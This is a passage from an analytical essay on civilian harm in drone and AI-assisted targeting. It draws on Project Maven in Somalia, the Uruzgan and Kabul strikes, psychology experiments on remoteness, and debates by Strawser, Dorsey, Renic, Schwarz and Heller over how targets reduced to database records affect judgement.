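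The higher rate is less certain than the higher total. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If every strike carried the same independent risk, a gap that large between the rates would appear by chance perhaps one time in four. The risk may really have risen, but the numbers are too small to establish it.

The records have limits too. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, and Hiiraan Online notes that several forces carry out drone strikes in Somalia, so some attacks may not have been American. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 for which Airwars rates the reporting as fair or the United States has confirmed the harm. The new analysis lists at least 104 deaths in four years, so it apparently includes weaker allegations.

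Official casualty figures can also be wrong. After an April 2018 strike near the town of El Buur, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians (The Intercept, 2019). A year later, the command admitted that the dead included a woman and a child.

Several other changes could explain the rise. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt noncombatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

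The campaign was probably growing before the software arrived. The War Horse reports no more than 19 declared strikes in any year up to 2016, so many of the 64 probably occurred in 2017. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports 47 acknowledged strikes in 2018 and a faster pace in early 2019.

The date Maven arrived is also weak evidence of when operators used it. Kraus reports that the special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful for detecting people and vehicles. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes Maven assisted, and some of the 153 strikes may have been carried out without its help.

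A better comparison would divide the record at March 2017 as well as at December. If harm per strike jumped after the rules changed and stayed level once Maven was in regular use, the rules would be the more likely cause. This comparison would still require knowing when the operators reconnected the software.

Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the counts support that conclusion. They cannot rule out a small benefit, however, because looser rules might have hidden it. Palantir told the journalists that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the Somali figures do not support that claim. They suggest that a force's rules and its demand for targets can outweigh any benefit from the software.

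The US military has acknowledged using Maven in only a few cases, including the February 2024 strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The strikes were retaliation for a drone attack, so Washington could choose when to launch them. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that months later the military judged it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died.

### What a force owes to people under fire

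Even if software does not spare civilians, a commander may have a duty to other people to act quickly. Soldiers under shellfire are entitled to expect their own side to try to stop the gun. People in a city within range of a launcher have at least as strong a claim, since they never agreed to take part in the war. When deliberation delays a strike in these cases, the resulting harm usually falls on them rather than on the person deliberating.

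The case for speed rules out a delay when waiting is expected to lead to more deaths than checking would prevent. The expected deaths from waiting are the chance that the target will do harm in the meantime, multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The expected deaths prevented by checking are the chance that the check will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the number of people the mistaken strike would kill.

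Suppose a gun kills one soldier every five minutes on average. An average of two soldiers would die during a ten-minute check and 0.2 during a one-minute look. If there is a one-in-ten chance that five people are in the house beside the gun, and the troops could withdraw safely if the observer saw anyone there, looking saves 0.5 lives on average. The one-minute look is therefore worth taking, but the ten-minute check is not unless it would reveal much more.

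Now suppose there are a thousand old buildings that pose no immediate danger, and one has become a school with a hundred pupils inside. The hypothetical 100 reviewers could divide up the buildings, spend 48 minutes on each, and finish in a single working day. If that is enough time to find the school, their review would save a hundred children.

People disagree about whether a commander may value a soldier's life above that of a foreign civilian. Some think a state owes its soldiers special protection because it sent them to fight. Others reply that soldiers carry weapons and have accepted risks that civilians have not. The answer could change what the commander does about the gun, but not about the old buildings, because no soldier is in danger while the staff check them.

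An advocate of speed can still argue that slower targeting prolongs the war and so leads to more civilian deaths. Suppose that fuller checks prolong a campaign by two days, and that the enemy kills ten civilians a day. The checks would have to prevent more than twenty deaths to justify the delay, which avoiding one strike on a school could do. If the enemy were killing five hundred civilians a day, the checks would have to prevent more than a thousand deaths, and the case for speed would be much stronger. The argument depends on whether extra strikes bring the end of the war closer, and on whether the headquarters could have avoided the delay by assigning more people to the checks.

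## What a safe distance does to judgement

When shells are falling on troops, every minute of checking may lead to a death. A drone crew in Nevada face no such danger, so we might expect them to judge more carefully than soldiers at the front. Critics of drone warfare often expect the reverse, because they think people kill more readily from far away.

In this dispute, "distance" can mean three things, and each could affect judgement differently. The first is the crew's safety from attack. The second is emotional remoteness, where a man's death would trouble the crew less than if he were in the same room. The third is a lack of local knowledge, where the crew cannot tell what behaviour is ordinary in the place they are watching or, for instance, why families there might travel at night.

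Safety, distance and poor understanding can each occur without the others. Emilio Lussu had good cover when he aimed at the Austrian officer, but still felt close enough to him to want a cigarette when the officer lit one. An infantryman patrolling a foreign valley is neither safe nor far away, but may understand little of what he sees. A drone crew may be safe, watch a man for days until they know his children's routine, and still mistake the water he loads into his car for explosives.

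### The duty to keep soldiers safe

Bradley Strawser served eight years in the US Air Force, partly as an anti-terrorism officer, according to UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*. Later, as a philosopher, he argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that armed forces often have a duty to use drones. His argument starts from what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk. Anyone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, avoid exposing that person to lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot.

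Strawser argues that if a pilot in Nevada could carry out a justified strike as well as a pilot over the target, the commander must use the drone. Sending the pilot over the target would endanger a life and gain nothing. Police reason the same way when they send a robot to dismantle a bomb. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser's view that drones continue "a long historical trajectory of removing a warrior ever farther from his foe".

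The duty does not apply if the drone crew would be worse at telling fighters from civilians, or if the war is unjust. Strawser therefore leaves critics to identify something morally important that an armed force loses when it moves its pilots out of danger.

He thinks judgement may improve. A rifleman who sees a man reach under his coat has to decide before the man can kill him, whereas a drone pilot can wait to see what comes out. Colleagues can watch the same video, and the crew can consult a lawyer. A crew with nobody at risk could have kept looking at the shoe that the Marines took for a grenade. Safety can therefore provide time and make holding fire a real option, two of the things deliberation requires, but it does not provide accurate facts or the authority to refuse.

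The crew's safety also gives them no extra time when they are protecting somebody in danger. In 2008 Human Rights Watch found that planned air strikes in Afghanistan rarely killed civilians, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Holding Fire Over Afghanistan* recounts. High civilian losses almost always came from rapid strikes, often in support of troops under attack. American special forces were especially likely to need such strikes because they worked in small, lightly armed groups, according to the geographer Derek Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (2)*, published on Geographical Imaginations.

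Walzer (2016), in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, accepts that drones fall under the same moral rules as other weapons, but argues that their low military and political risk tempts governments to use them more and to relax the rules. He believes American presidents have done so without public debate. Strawser's defenders can answer that a government's recklessness is no reason to endanger pilots. But if the temptation is predictable, drones differ from crewed aircraft in more than the pilot's safety. Looser rules also permit crews to strike on weaker evidence.

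Another objection concerns respect for the enemy. The philosopher Thomas Nagel held that fighting justly requires a relationship with the person attacked, in which the attacker acknowledges what makes that person a legitimate target, such as his part in the fighting. Robert Sparrow uses this idea against autonomous weapons. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins note in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that such an objection may also count against long-distance weapons that nearly everyone accepts. They suggest instead that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to agents who can understand the value of a human life. This account rules out robots but not drone pilots, however far away they are. Critics fear, however, that remoteness can stop a pilot from thinking about the value of a life, even if he is able to understand it.

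### Whether remoteness makes killing easier

Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who taught psychology at West Point, made the best-known case for this fear in *On Killing* (1995). He argued that most people strongly resist killing another person, and that this resistance weakens with range, from greatest when a soldier has to use a knife to least for bomber and artillery crews. At what he called maximum range, a killer cannot make out individual victims without an instrument such as binoculars, radar or a television camera. Grossman wrote that he had found nobody who had refused to kill at that range or been traumatised by doing so. The Society Pages, a sociology website, similarly reports a link between the guilt bomber crews felt and the height from which they dropped their bombs.

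Grossman's evidence for the resistance included a claim by the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall that only 15 to 20% of American riflemen in the Second World War fired at the enemy. Later historians have doubted that Marshall ever collected the data. Besides, some soldiers close to the enemy may hold their fire because they fear drawing fire in return. Drones also fit Grossman's scheme badly, because their crews kill at what he defines as maximum range but see individual people on camera.

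Experiments can separate the effect of nearness from the effect of danger. In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told participants that they were helping to study how punishment affects learning. An experimenter instructed them to give another volunteer an electric shock for each wrong answer, in steps up to 450 volts. The other volunteer was really an actor and received no shocks. Milgram varied how close the actor was to the participant, with 40 participants in each condition.

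| Where the victim was | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In another room, with only his pounding on the wall audible | 26 of 40 |
| In another room, with his voice audible | 25 of 40 |
| In the same room | 16 of 40 |
| In the same room, with the participant pressing his hand onto the shock plate | 12 of 40 |

In Milgram's obedience experiments, hearing the victim's protests hardly changed how many participants obeyed, but fewer obeyed when they were in the same room as him. When the experimenter left and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth obeyed to the end. A drone crew are far from the people they may kill, but superiors and ground controllers can talk to them throughout. If Milgram's results carry over, both conditions would make the crew more likely to go along with a strike. They may not carry over, because his participants were told to hurt someone they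 knew to be innocent. Researchers who have studied his archive also report that many participants doubted the shocks were real, which may have been easier when the victim was out of sight.

Abraham Rutchick and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2017, which Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes. They showed 317 students a machine that appeared to grind up ladybirds, gave each student ten of the insects in plastic capsules, and asked them to kill at least two. Some sat two feet from the machine. The others watched and heard it over a video link, and half of these believed that it stood in a laboratory on the other side of the country. Students in the same room killed fewer ladybirds than those who killed remotely. Among the remote students, however, the extra thousands of miles made no significant difference. (The machine was a fake, and the ladybirds survived.)

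The researchers concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance. Live video evidently did not make up for being absent, which is a reason to doubt that a drone's camera restores whatever inhibition a soldier feels at close quarters. But drone crews may watch a family for days, far longer than the few minutes the students spent watching insects. The students had also been asked to kill at least two ladybirds, and they did not have to identify combatants. After another experiment on killing insects, which found that people kill more once they have begun, the researchers cautiously told The Psychologist that results like theirs might help to generate questions about real violence.

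Nagel and Waldmann, in *On having very long arms*, found that people think someone has a stronger duty to help a victim when that person's means of helping are close to the victim, even if the person is far away. A drone puts a camera and a missile near the people below, so its crew might feel more responsible for them than one would expect from the distance. This is only an analogy, since the experiments concerned duties to help.

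Even a crew who regard the people on their screens as fully human may readily kill those they believe are guilty. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, asked people how far they saw victims as capable of thought and feeling. Those who denied victims these capacities were more likely to support drone strikes that led to civilian casualties, but no more likely to support strikes that killed terrorists. The respondents were mostly members of the public, but their answers suggest that remoteness is more dangerous to bystanders than to suspects, whose safety depends on somebody checking whether they really are fighters.

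### What drone crews feel afterwards

Some drone crews suffer from what they do, which suggests that remoteness does not simply remove concern. For *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators* (2014), Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3%, or about 47 people, reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That was well below the 10 to 18% they cited for troops returning from deployment, but it was not the complete absence of trauma that Grossman described.

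Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. The drone pilots had higher raw rates of mental health problems. Once the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and earlier deployments, the rates no longer differed significantly.

Neither study isolates the effect of killing. Drone crews work long, rotating shifts in understaffed units and then drive home to their families, which would strain them even if they never fired a missile. A checklist for post-traumatic stress may also miss moral injury, the harm people suffer when they judge that they have violated a deeply held moral belief. *Drones, Risk and Moral Injury* argues that drone operators can suffer moral injury even though they face no physical risk, and so become victims of their own violence.

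The surveys are good evidence that crews do not treat war as a video game, but weaker evidence that they judge well. A pilot may grieve over a strike because he realised too late what he had been looking at.

### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team and about 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. They intercepted radio calls for fighters to gather. A few miles north, a gunship crew spotted vehicles driving towards the village. When the gunship ran low on fuel, a Predator drone flown by a crew in Nevada took over the watch.

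The Predator crew followed three vehicles for more than three hours. At 8:46 two American helicopters destroyed them on the orders of the ground commander at Khod. Holder (2021) recounts in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* that the passengers were Hazaras, members of an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted. They had chosen to travel together and in the dark for safety. American investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, village elders named 23, and nobody found any weapons.

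Major General Timothy McHale led the official inquiry, which blamed the Predator crew for inaccurate reports and for ignoring or downplaying signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The inquiry's file includes a transcript of everything the crew said during the operation, which Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* follows hour by hour.

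The transcript shows how expectation shaped what the crew saw. Image analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported one child beside a vehicle, then two. The crew doubted it, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to call children than rifles. He passed the report on as "possible children". When the crew saw what looked like a scuffle, he told the ground controller, without asking the analysts, that the men might be using human shields. When the passengers stopped for the dawn prayer, a crew member treated this as something the Taliban do. When nobody could see weapons, the crew supposed that the men had hidden them.

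Just before seven, two American jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from the direct route to Khod. One analyst wrote to the crew that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far from the troops to be outflanking them. The crew never passed on her assessment. When investigators later asked the ground controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack, he said it could have travelled north.

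Emotional remoteness may have played a part. The crew admired one of the trucks as a target and discussed how the survivors would run. But they also cared a great deal about the Americans at Khod, whose controller they could hear on the radio. The pilot told investigators that treating the vehicles as a threat was the "most conservative" call because it kept the troops safe. He was emotionally close to one group and remote from the other, which fits the finding that people need not dehumanise those they believe to be dangerous.

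Local knowledge would have helped the crew to recognise an ordinary prayer stop, but it did not prevent the Afghans with the special forces from making the same mistake. They said that nobody drove down from that area at night with lights on, and misread the exception as a sign that the vehicles were bringing reinforcements.

The people following the vehicles differed in how far away they were and how much danger they faced, which allows a rough comparison.

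| Who | Where | In danger from the vehicles? | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground commander | Khod | Believed so | A Taliban force was trying to surround him |
| Predator crew | Nevada | No | Probably attackers |
| Image analysts | Florida | No | Vehicles leaving the area, probably with a child or teenager aboard |
| Headquarters staff | Kandahar | No | No grounds for an air strike |
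| The colonel above them | Bagram | No | Attackers getting closer |

Neither safety nor remoteness alone explains how people judged the threat. The crew in Nevada and the analysts in Florida were both safe and far from Khod, but the analysts did not make the crew's error. The helicopter crews were much closer and still fired, having set out believing that dozens of Taliban were advancing on a twelve-man team. By Holder's account, the first report of women in the wreckage came within six minutes of the strike.

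Holder argues instead that the personnel had already decided that a strike was desirable, and so searched the scene for whatever the rules of engagement required, such as weapons, men of fighting age and hostile movement. They gave much less thought to whether the passengers were insurgents at all. This fits the crew's conversation well. But the same rules had kept the gunship from attacking at five in the morning, because its crew could not confirm that the vehicles were hostile, and a military lawyer at Kandahar later relied on them to oppose the strike. The rules' effect depended on whether the person applying them was looking for permission to strike or for a reason to doubt. Holder acknowledges that he cannot tell from one case how common the pattern is.

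### A white Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport during the American evacuation. Three days later, American drones followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours, because intelligence had warned of another attack involving such a car. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and spent the day giving colleagues lifts and filling containers with water. When he pulled into the courtyard of his home, a drone crew fired a missile that killed ten people, seven of them children.

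The Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks before admitting the mistake. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported that November that he had found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the deaths to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. He also found that the video showed a child at the house about two minutes before the launch, although someone watching live could easily have missed the child. His recommendations included better checks for civilians and ways to challenge a strike team's assumptions.

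The team had eight hours, less than for a planned strike but longer than the minutes that many dynamic targets get. Their fear of another bombing was reasonable, but white Corollas are so common in Kabul that the match with the warning meant little. Suppose the city had 10,000 of them and one carried a bomb. Suppose also that one innocent driver in a hundred would stop at an address the analysts suspected, and that one in ten of those would load heavy containers. The bomber would do both, but so would about ten innocent drivers, so the chance that this car carried the bomb would be about one in eleven.

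Watching for longer would have improved those odds only if the team had looked for something that would distinguish a bomber from an aid worker, such as where the containers came from. Seeing more stops and errands could make the case feel stronger without adding much evidence.

Justifying the strike by expected deaths assumes that the missile was the only way to stop the bomb. On that assumption, a one-in-eleven chance of a bomb that would kill 180 people means about 16 deaths on average if the car is left alone, against the ten people killed in the courtyard. But the car was parked at a house, not at the airport gate, so the team could have kept watching it, or guards could have closed a road. Waiting risked having to strike later in a crowded street, which is a serious argument for acting early. To weigh that argument properly, the team would have needed a realistic estimate of how likely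 they were to be wrong and of who was in the courtyard.

The team could see Ahmadi's movements in detail despite their distance from the victims. Those movements looked more suspicious than they were because the team lacked local knowledge, and the bombing had shaped what they expected to see. Haste then reduced the chance that anyone would correct the error.

### Who uses the time

A commander of the Air Force wing that flew the Predators once boasted of their endurance by saying, "We own time." At Uruzgan the drone gave American forces more than three hours, but they used little of it to check whether the vehicles were a threat.

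The special forces headquarters at Kandahar, which oversaw the team at Khod, showed the Predator's video on a giant screen all night. The captain on duty had been in the post for three weeks. He monitored the reports but did not wake any of the three senior officers asleep nearby, and the headquarters log has no entries for two hours after 5:36. Meanwhile, the ground commander asked for aircraft as a precaution, but his request was wrongly passed along the chain as a call from troops already in a fight, so the helicopter crews set off in a hurry.

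The day shift reacted differently. A more experienced captain took over at 7:35 and fetched the headquarters lawyer, Brad Cowan, who arrived shortly after eight. Cowan saw no hostile act or intent in the video and advised against a strike. He also took the reports of a child seriously, reasoning that anyone who looked like a child in such a poor picture must be quite young. The headquarters commander later said that he and his staff "felt like we had time". They decided to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

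People in no immediate danger consulted one another and found an alternative to killing, which is how Strawser's corollary should work. But the ground commander never heard about it. To reach him, Kandahar had to send a text message to the Predator crew, who would radio the controller, who would ask the commander to switch on his satellite phone. The commander insisted that he had reported his decision to attack between 8:20 and 8:30, but the day captain insisted that headquarters would have stopped the strike if it had known. Investigators could not settle the matter because the records they received ended at 6:50.

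Officers at a safe headquarters could also be impatient. At Bagram, Colonel Gus Benton walked into his operations centre and asked whether they had attacked yet. His deputy defended the ground commander's decision to wait, and Benton rejected this with an obscenity. He then telephoned Kandahar, and the commander there thought he wanted a strike. Benton told investigators that he believed the vehicles were getting closer to Khod, though he had not looked at a map.

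McHale's inquiry credited the ground commander with "tactical patience" because he let the situation develop for several hours. But patience helps only if new information can change the decision, and the reports he received during those hours came from a crew who had mostly made up their minds. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, formally reprimanded four officers and admonished two others. He also ordered changes to training, including standard terms for use under stress, since a word like "flanking" can suggest a hostile intention that nobody has established.

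A crew that nobody can hit cannot cite self-defence as a reason to hurry. It can say that other people are in danger, but somebody then has to check whether they are. At Uruzgan this check began less than an hour before the strike, when Cowan reached the operations centre and asked how far the vehicles were from the troops. A sergeant measured the distance on a digital map and found that it was 12.8 kilometres, more than twice what it had been when the gunship first saw the vehicles.

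## What is lost when a target arrives as data

The lawyer at Kandahar could watch the three vehicles on a screen before he advised against attacking them. An approver often has less information, because the target arrives as a record, such as a row in a database or a dot on a map with a few facts attached. Staffs kept these records on paper long before computers, and every large campaign needs them. But an approver who relies on a record can weigh only what is in it, and other people decided what kinds of facts it could contain.

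### The workshop as a record

If the brick workshop reaches the approver as data, the entry might give a category (rocket store), coordinates, a confidence score of 87%, the time of the latest image and an estimate of two civilian deaths.

Image-recognition software may produce both the category and the score. Renic and Schwarz (2023) explain in *Crimes of Dispassion* that such software receives a picture as an array of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. A score of 87% describes how well the picture matches earlier ones with the same label, not the probability that a strike would be right, though a tired reader could take it as a general grade for the target.

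An analyst may also know a man only from records of his phone calls, movements and contacts, which software can combine into a single score. One man might score 80 because he carried crates into a rocket store. Another might also score 80 because he often phones a local commander, who is his brother. An approver who sees only the scores cannot tell the men apart.

The workshop's entry has no field to record that the men inside are frightened conscripts who will leave within the hour, or that the owner let them in at gunpoint. It may also have no field for how common the suspicious signs are, which mattered a great deal in the case of the white Corolla in Kabul. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) retells a similar hypothetical case from the RAND Corporation, in which a decision-support system points a commander to a white Jeep with a black roof.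 He orders one destroyed, and it turns out to be carrying civilians.

An analyst can put any of this in a written note. But somebody has to think it worth writing down, and a busy approver has to open the note.

A zero in the field for civilians present can mean that somebody looked and saw nobody, or that nobody looked. In West Mosul, a zero would have been very weak evidence that no civilians were in the building, because no camera had covered it for two days. Dates can also mislead if they show when a clerk last edited the entry rather than when anyone last examined the place. An outdated record can then look current, as seems to have happened at Minab.

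### Order, colour and defaults

The order of the records can also affect which targets the approver considers. Suppose a headquarters grades the military value of targets from 0 to 10. A rocket store gets 9, with four expected civilian deaths. A radar gets 8 and a fuel depot 6, with no expected deaths at either. If the list is sorted by military value, the rocket store comes first. If the software subtracts one point for each expected death, the store falls to 5 and comes last, and an approver who has time for only two targets before the aircraft leave will never reach it. If the software subtracts half a point per death, the store gets 7 and comes second, so the approver will consider it.

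Whoever chose between one point and half a point made a moral choice about the value of a life, and the person approving the target may not know that anyone made it.

Early impressions are hard to shift. Heller describes a 1995 experiment with operators of the Patriot air defence system, who watched aircraft appear one at a time on a screen and decided whether to attack. Some of the information about each aircraft suggested a friend and some an enemy. The earlier the misleading information appeared, the more likely the operators were to rely on it, and better information that came later often did not change their minds.

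A red icon could have the same effect, since the approver sees the colour before reading anything about the target. If the map uses the same red for launchers an analyst has confirmed and for possible launchers only software has flagged, the approver starts with the same impression of both. The Patriot experiment varied the order of information, not its colour, so this is an inference, though a modest one.

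People in a hurry tend to leave defaults alone. If a weapon and a time are already filled in, an officer can approve the strike with one click but needs several to ask for a smaller bomb or a later hour. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey adds that a commander may receive a few recommended options without learning how many others existed or how the software ranked them, which she compares to looking at the world through a straw.

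Like software, a colonel's briefing slides put targets in an order and leave things out, but an approver can ask the colonel why one target comes first, and the colonel can usually answer.

### From judgement to calculation

Dorsey sees displays like these as the latest stage of a habit American forces picked up in the Vietnam War. Officials there used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score villages on factors such as enemy presence and government control. The scores looked exact, but they depended on subjective reports, and some of the data were manipulated. Critics later called the mistake of treating what cannot be measured as unimportant the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the Defense Secretary who relied heavily on such figures.

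Dorsey follows the habit through later decades. Estimates of collateral damage at first covered infrastructure, then increasingly civilian deaths. A doctrine called network-centric warfare linked sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces could act faster on shared data. After 2001, American drones carried out "signature strikes" on people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, even when nobody knew their names. She also cites casualty thresholds. In her view, AI lets armed forces do all this faster and on a larger scale, but did not start it.

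She argues that, in law, proportionality calls for a judgement about a particular case. Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, commanders have a "fairly broad margin of judgement" and should use common sense and good faith. When the record gives a figure for deaths, a commander may start from that figure and adjust it too little. He may also overlook harm that has no figure, such as families losing their homes or livelihoods.

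Dorsey's most original point is that the order of the questions matters. Under the law as she reads it, a force must first do everything feasible to avoid harming civilians, and only then ask whether the remaining harm is excessive. A commander who begins by asking whether four civilian deaths are too many has already accepted those deaths, and the staff may never ask whether striking at a later hour would avoid them all.

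Her history shows that armed forces have repeatedly trusted figures too much. She sees a risk that commanders today will let an estimate settle the matter, but her history does not show how often they do. She also accepts, as NATO doctrine does, that numbers can inform a commander's judgement.

Heller reports that the lawyer Elliot Winter would go further and calculate the whole judgment by comparing the number of people an attack would kill with the number it would save. If the rockets would have killed ten people and the strike kills two, the strike passes. This would usefully require the staff to state what they think the rockets would do. But it works only when the military advantage consists of saving lives fairly directly. Heller, who does not oppose the use of machines, doubts that anyone can always convert harm and military advantage into comparable numbers. His example is a strike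 that would wreck vital civilian infrastructure to destroy one tank with four soldiers in it.

### Two strikes with four expected deaths

Dorsey's argument can be tested on two imaginary strikes that look identical in the database.

| | Store beside a garage | Store beneath a flat |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Rocket store | Rocket store |
| Confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Expected civilian deaths | 4 | 4 |
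| Who would die | Four mechanics on a night shift | A grandmother and three children |
| Why they are there | It is their workplace | The attacker's leaflets told them to leave another district |
| What the rockets can do | A crew will fire them at a town before dawn | Nothing for now, as the enemy has no launcher nearby |
| Cost of waiting | The rockets will be gone | Small, as the family moves out on Friday |

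Any calculation that uses only the category, the confidence and the deaths must treat the two strikes alike. But most people would think the strike beside the garage is at least arguable and the one beneath the flat is wrong, at any rate before Friday.

A good targeting lawyer would catch much of the difference between the two cases without any philosophy. Destroying rockets that nobody can fire offers less military advantage, and a force that loses little by waiting until Friday has to wait. If a headquarters added fields for launchers and for the consequences of delay, the records of the two cases would differ. So part of what Dorsey fears comes from poor records rather than from records as such.

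The leaflets are harder to deal with. The family is in the flat because it did what the attacker's leaflets asked, and the attacker surely owes it something for that. A developer could add a field for leaflets, but only after somebody had thought of it, and that field won't help when the next family is at a target for a different reason.

The children's ages raise a different difficulty. If the software counts each child as two adults, the flat scores seven and the garage four. This weighting may be an improvement, but an approver who sees only a seven cannot tell that it includes a judgement about children, and so cannot dispute it.

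An estimate of four deaths could mean that four people will almost certainly die, or that there is a one-in-25 chance that a hundred people are sheltering in the basement. The average is the same, but in the second case it would be well worth sending somebody to look at the basement.

Still, the number is useful. If an officer approved the strike on the flat and refused the one on the garage, a colleague could point to the four on both forms and ask why. The decision would be harder to question if the officer had written only "some civilian risk" on each.

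### Systematic killing

Renic and Schwarz are concerned more with what a system of records does to the people who use it than with miscalculation. They argue that some of the worst killing in history was cold and well organised, and that such killing weakens moral restraint on both sides of the weapon. The person attacked becomes a member of a category, with no chance to show that he does not belong there, while the attacker becomes part of the process and stops feeling responsible for its result.

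The mechanism comes from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who wrote about massacres in 1973. Kelman thought that hatred alone did not explain them, and asked what weakens people's ordinary reluctance to kill. Orders from a legitimate authority let people feel that the decision is not theirs. Routine divides the work into small steps, so each person concentrates on doing a step correctly and has fewer occasions for moral doubt. Dehumanisation removes the victims from the group to whom moral rules apply.

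In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the body count, which rewarded units for killing. Troops came to treat almost anyone in loose black clothing as a possible enemy, and Wayne Smith, a medic, recalled that the practice had ruined the soldiers' values. Renic and Schwarz also quote an intelligence source on America's drone campaigns, who said that a hunted man was "just a 'selector' to an analyst", meaning an identifier used to track him. The source added that people eventually stopped using the man's name.

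Renic and Schwarz say that they are not equating modern weapons with genocide, and that armies need systems. But their method has a weakness. Studying atrocities that involved lists, categories and routines can make the lists themselves seem to blame. Hospitals and refugee agencies also turn people into records, usually to help them, and militaries keep no-strike lists to protect people. A headquarters could count the civilians it spared as systematically as the enemies it killed. In Vietnam, the reward for killing may have done more damage than the counting.

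### When a person approves each target

*Crimes of Dispassion* is about autonomous weapons, and some of its premises fail once a person must approve each target. One is that the weapon cannot understand what a human life is worth, which a human approver can. Another, which Renic and Schwarz take from Christof Heyns, a former UN human rights expert, is that the person attacked has nobody to whose humanity he could appeal. Being able to appeal matters less than it may seem, because Graves's bather did not know anyone was there and so made no appeal. He had a chance only because the man with the rifle could see him bathing.

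The claim about categories carries over, since the same software can fill in the approver's record. The claim about routine also carries over. It never depended on autonomous weapons, because people made the decisions in Vietnam and in the drone campaigns. A later essay, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025), cites a Bloomberg report that Maven's users could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Someone working at that rate is doing what Kelman described, though an officer rejecting obvious mistakes might work just as quickly.

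Kelman's point about authority applies only in part. An approver, unlike a missile, can refuse a recommendation, but may be less likely to do so when the software seems cleverer than they are, as automation bias would predict.

It is also uncertain how far recording targets as data leads the people who act on it to dehumanise them. Renic and Schwarz concede in a note that dehumanisation in the drone programme worked mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts by crews describe intimacy and strain. Those crews watched their targets for days. An approver who sees only a record has no such corrective, so the argument may apply more to approvers than to pilots.

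### Fear, anger and the real soldier

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks the critics worry about the wrong danger, since soldiers commit crimes out of fear or because the enemy has just killed a friend. He wrote in 2013 that engineers can build robots without emotions that "cloud their judgment or result in anger and frustration". Heyns opposed such weapons but accepted that they would typically not act from revenge or panic.

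Heller, a professor of international law, supplies much of the evidence. In one study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. In another, highly anxious police officers shot at about one in five suspects who were trying to surrender. Angry American soldiers were more likely to hit civilians and damage their property unnecessarily. Heller concludes that the critics compare machines with a nonexistent ideal soldier who sees clearly and controls his feelings.

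Heller applies the same test to compassion, which the critics value. He accepts that it occurs in war, but thinks that anger and stress do more harm than compassion does good. Sparing a lawful target can also lead to deaths later, as the sergeant at Anzio feared when Trevelyan let the German go. Heller also sees no reason to believe that soldiers judge proportionality well. He notes that many military lawyers doubt that anyone can apply such a vague standard.

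In his 2025 reply to his critics, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller adds that the law itself uses simple categories. A person is either a combatant or a civilian, and either fighting or surrendering. Soldiers can usually tell which from what they see. A soldier who privately wants to give up remains a target until he raises his hands. If troops were legally required to know what people were thinking, they would break the law far more often. On this view, the law is partly meant to work from a short record with few categories, and much of what such a record leaves out ought to be left out.

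This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks more context always makes a strike more lawful. It is a weaker reply to the claim that something is lost when a target arrives as data, because the categories determine only whom a force may attack. Someone still has to decide whether to attack, and the conscripts' age or the leaflets could affect that decision. Heller grants that some cases need human understanding. In his example, two boys have realistic toy guns, and a soldier might understand their frightened mother better than a machine would.

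Schwarz and Renic reply that Heller judges people more harshly than machines. He cites a system that recognises weapons with nearly 95% certainty, but they traced that figure to a company's promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls. Heller now agrees that such claims deserve suspicion, and insists only that the comparison between people and machines should rest on evidence. That seems right for both, since judging soldiers at their worst is no fairer than judging machines by their promotional videos.

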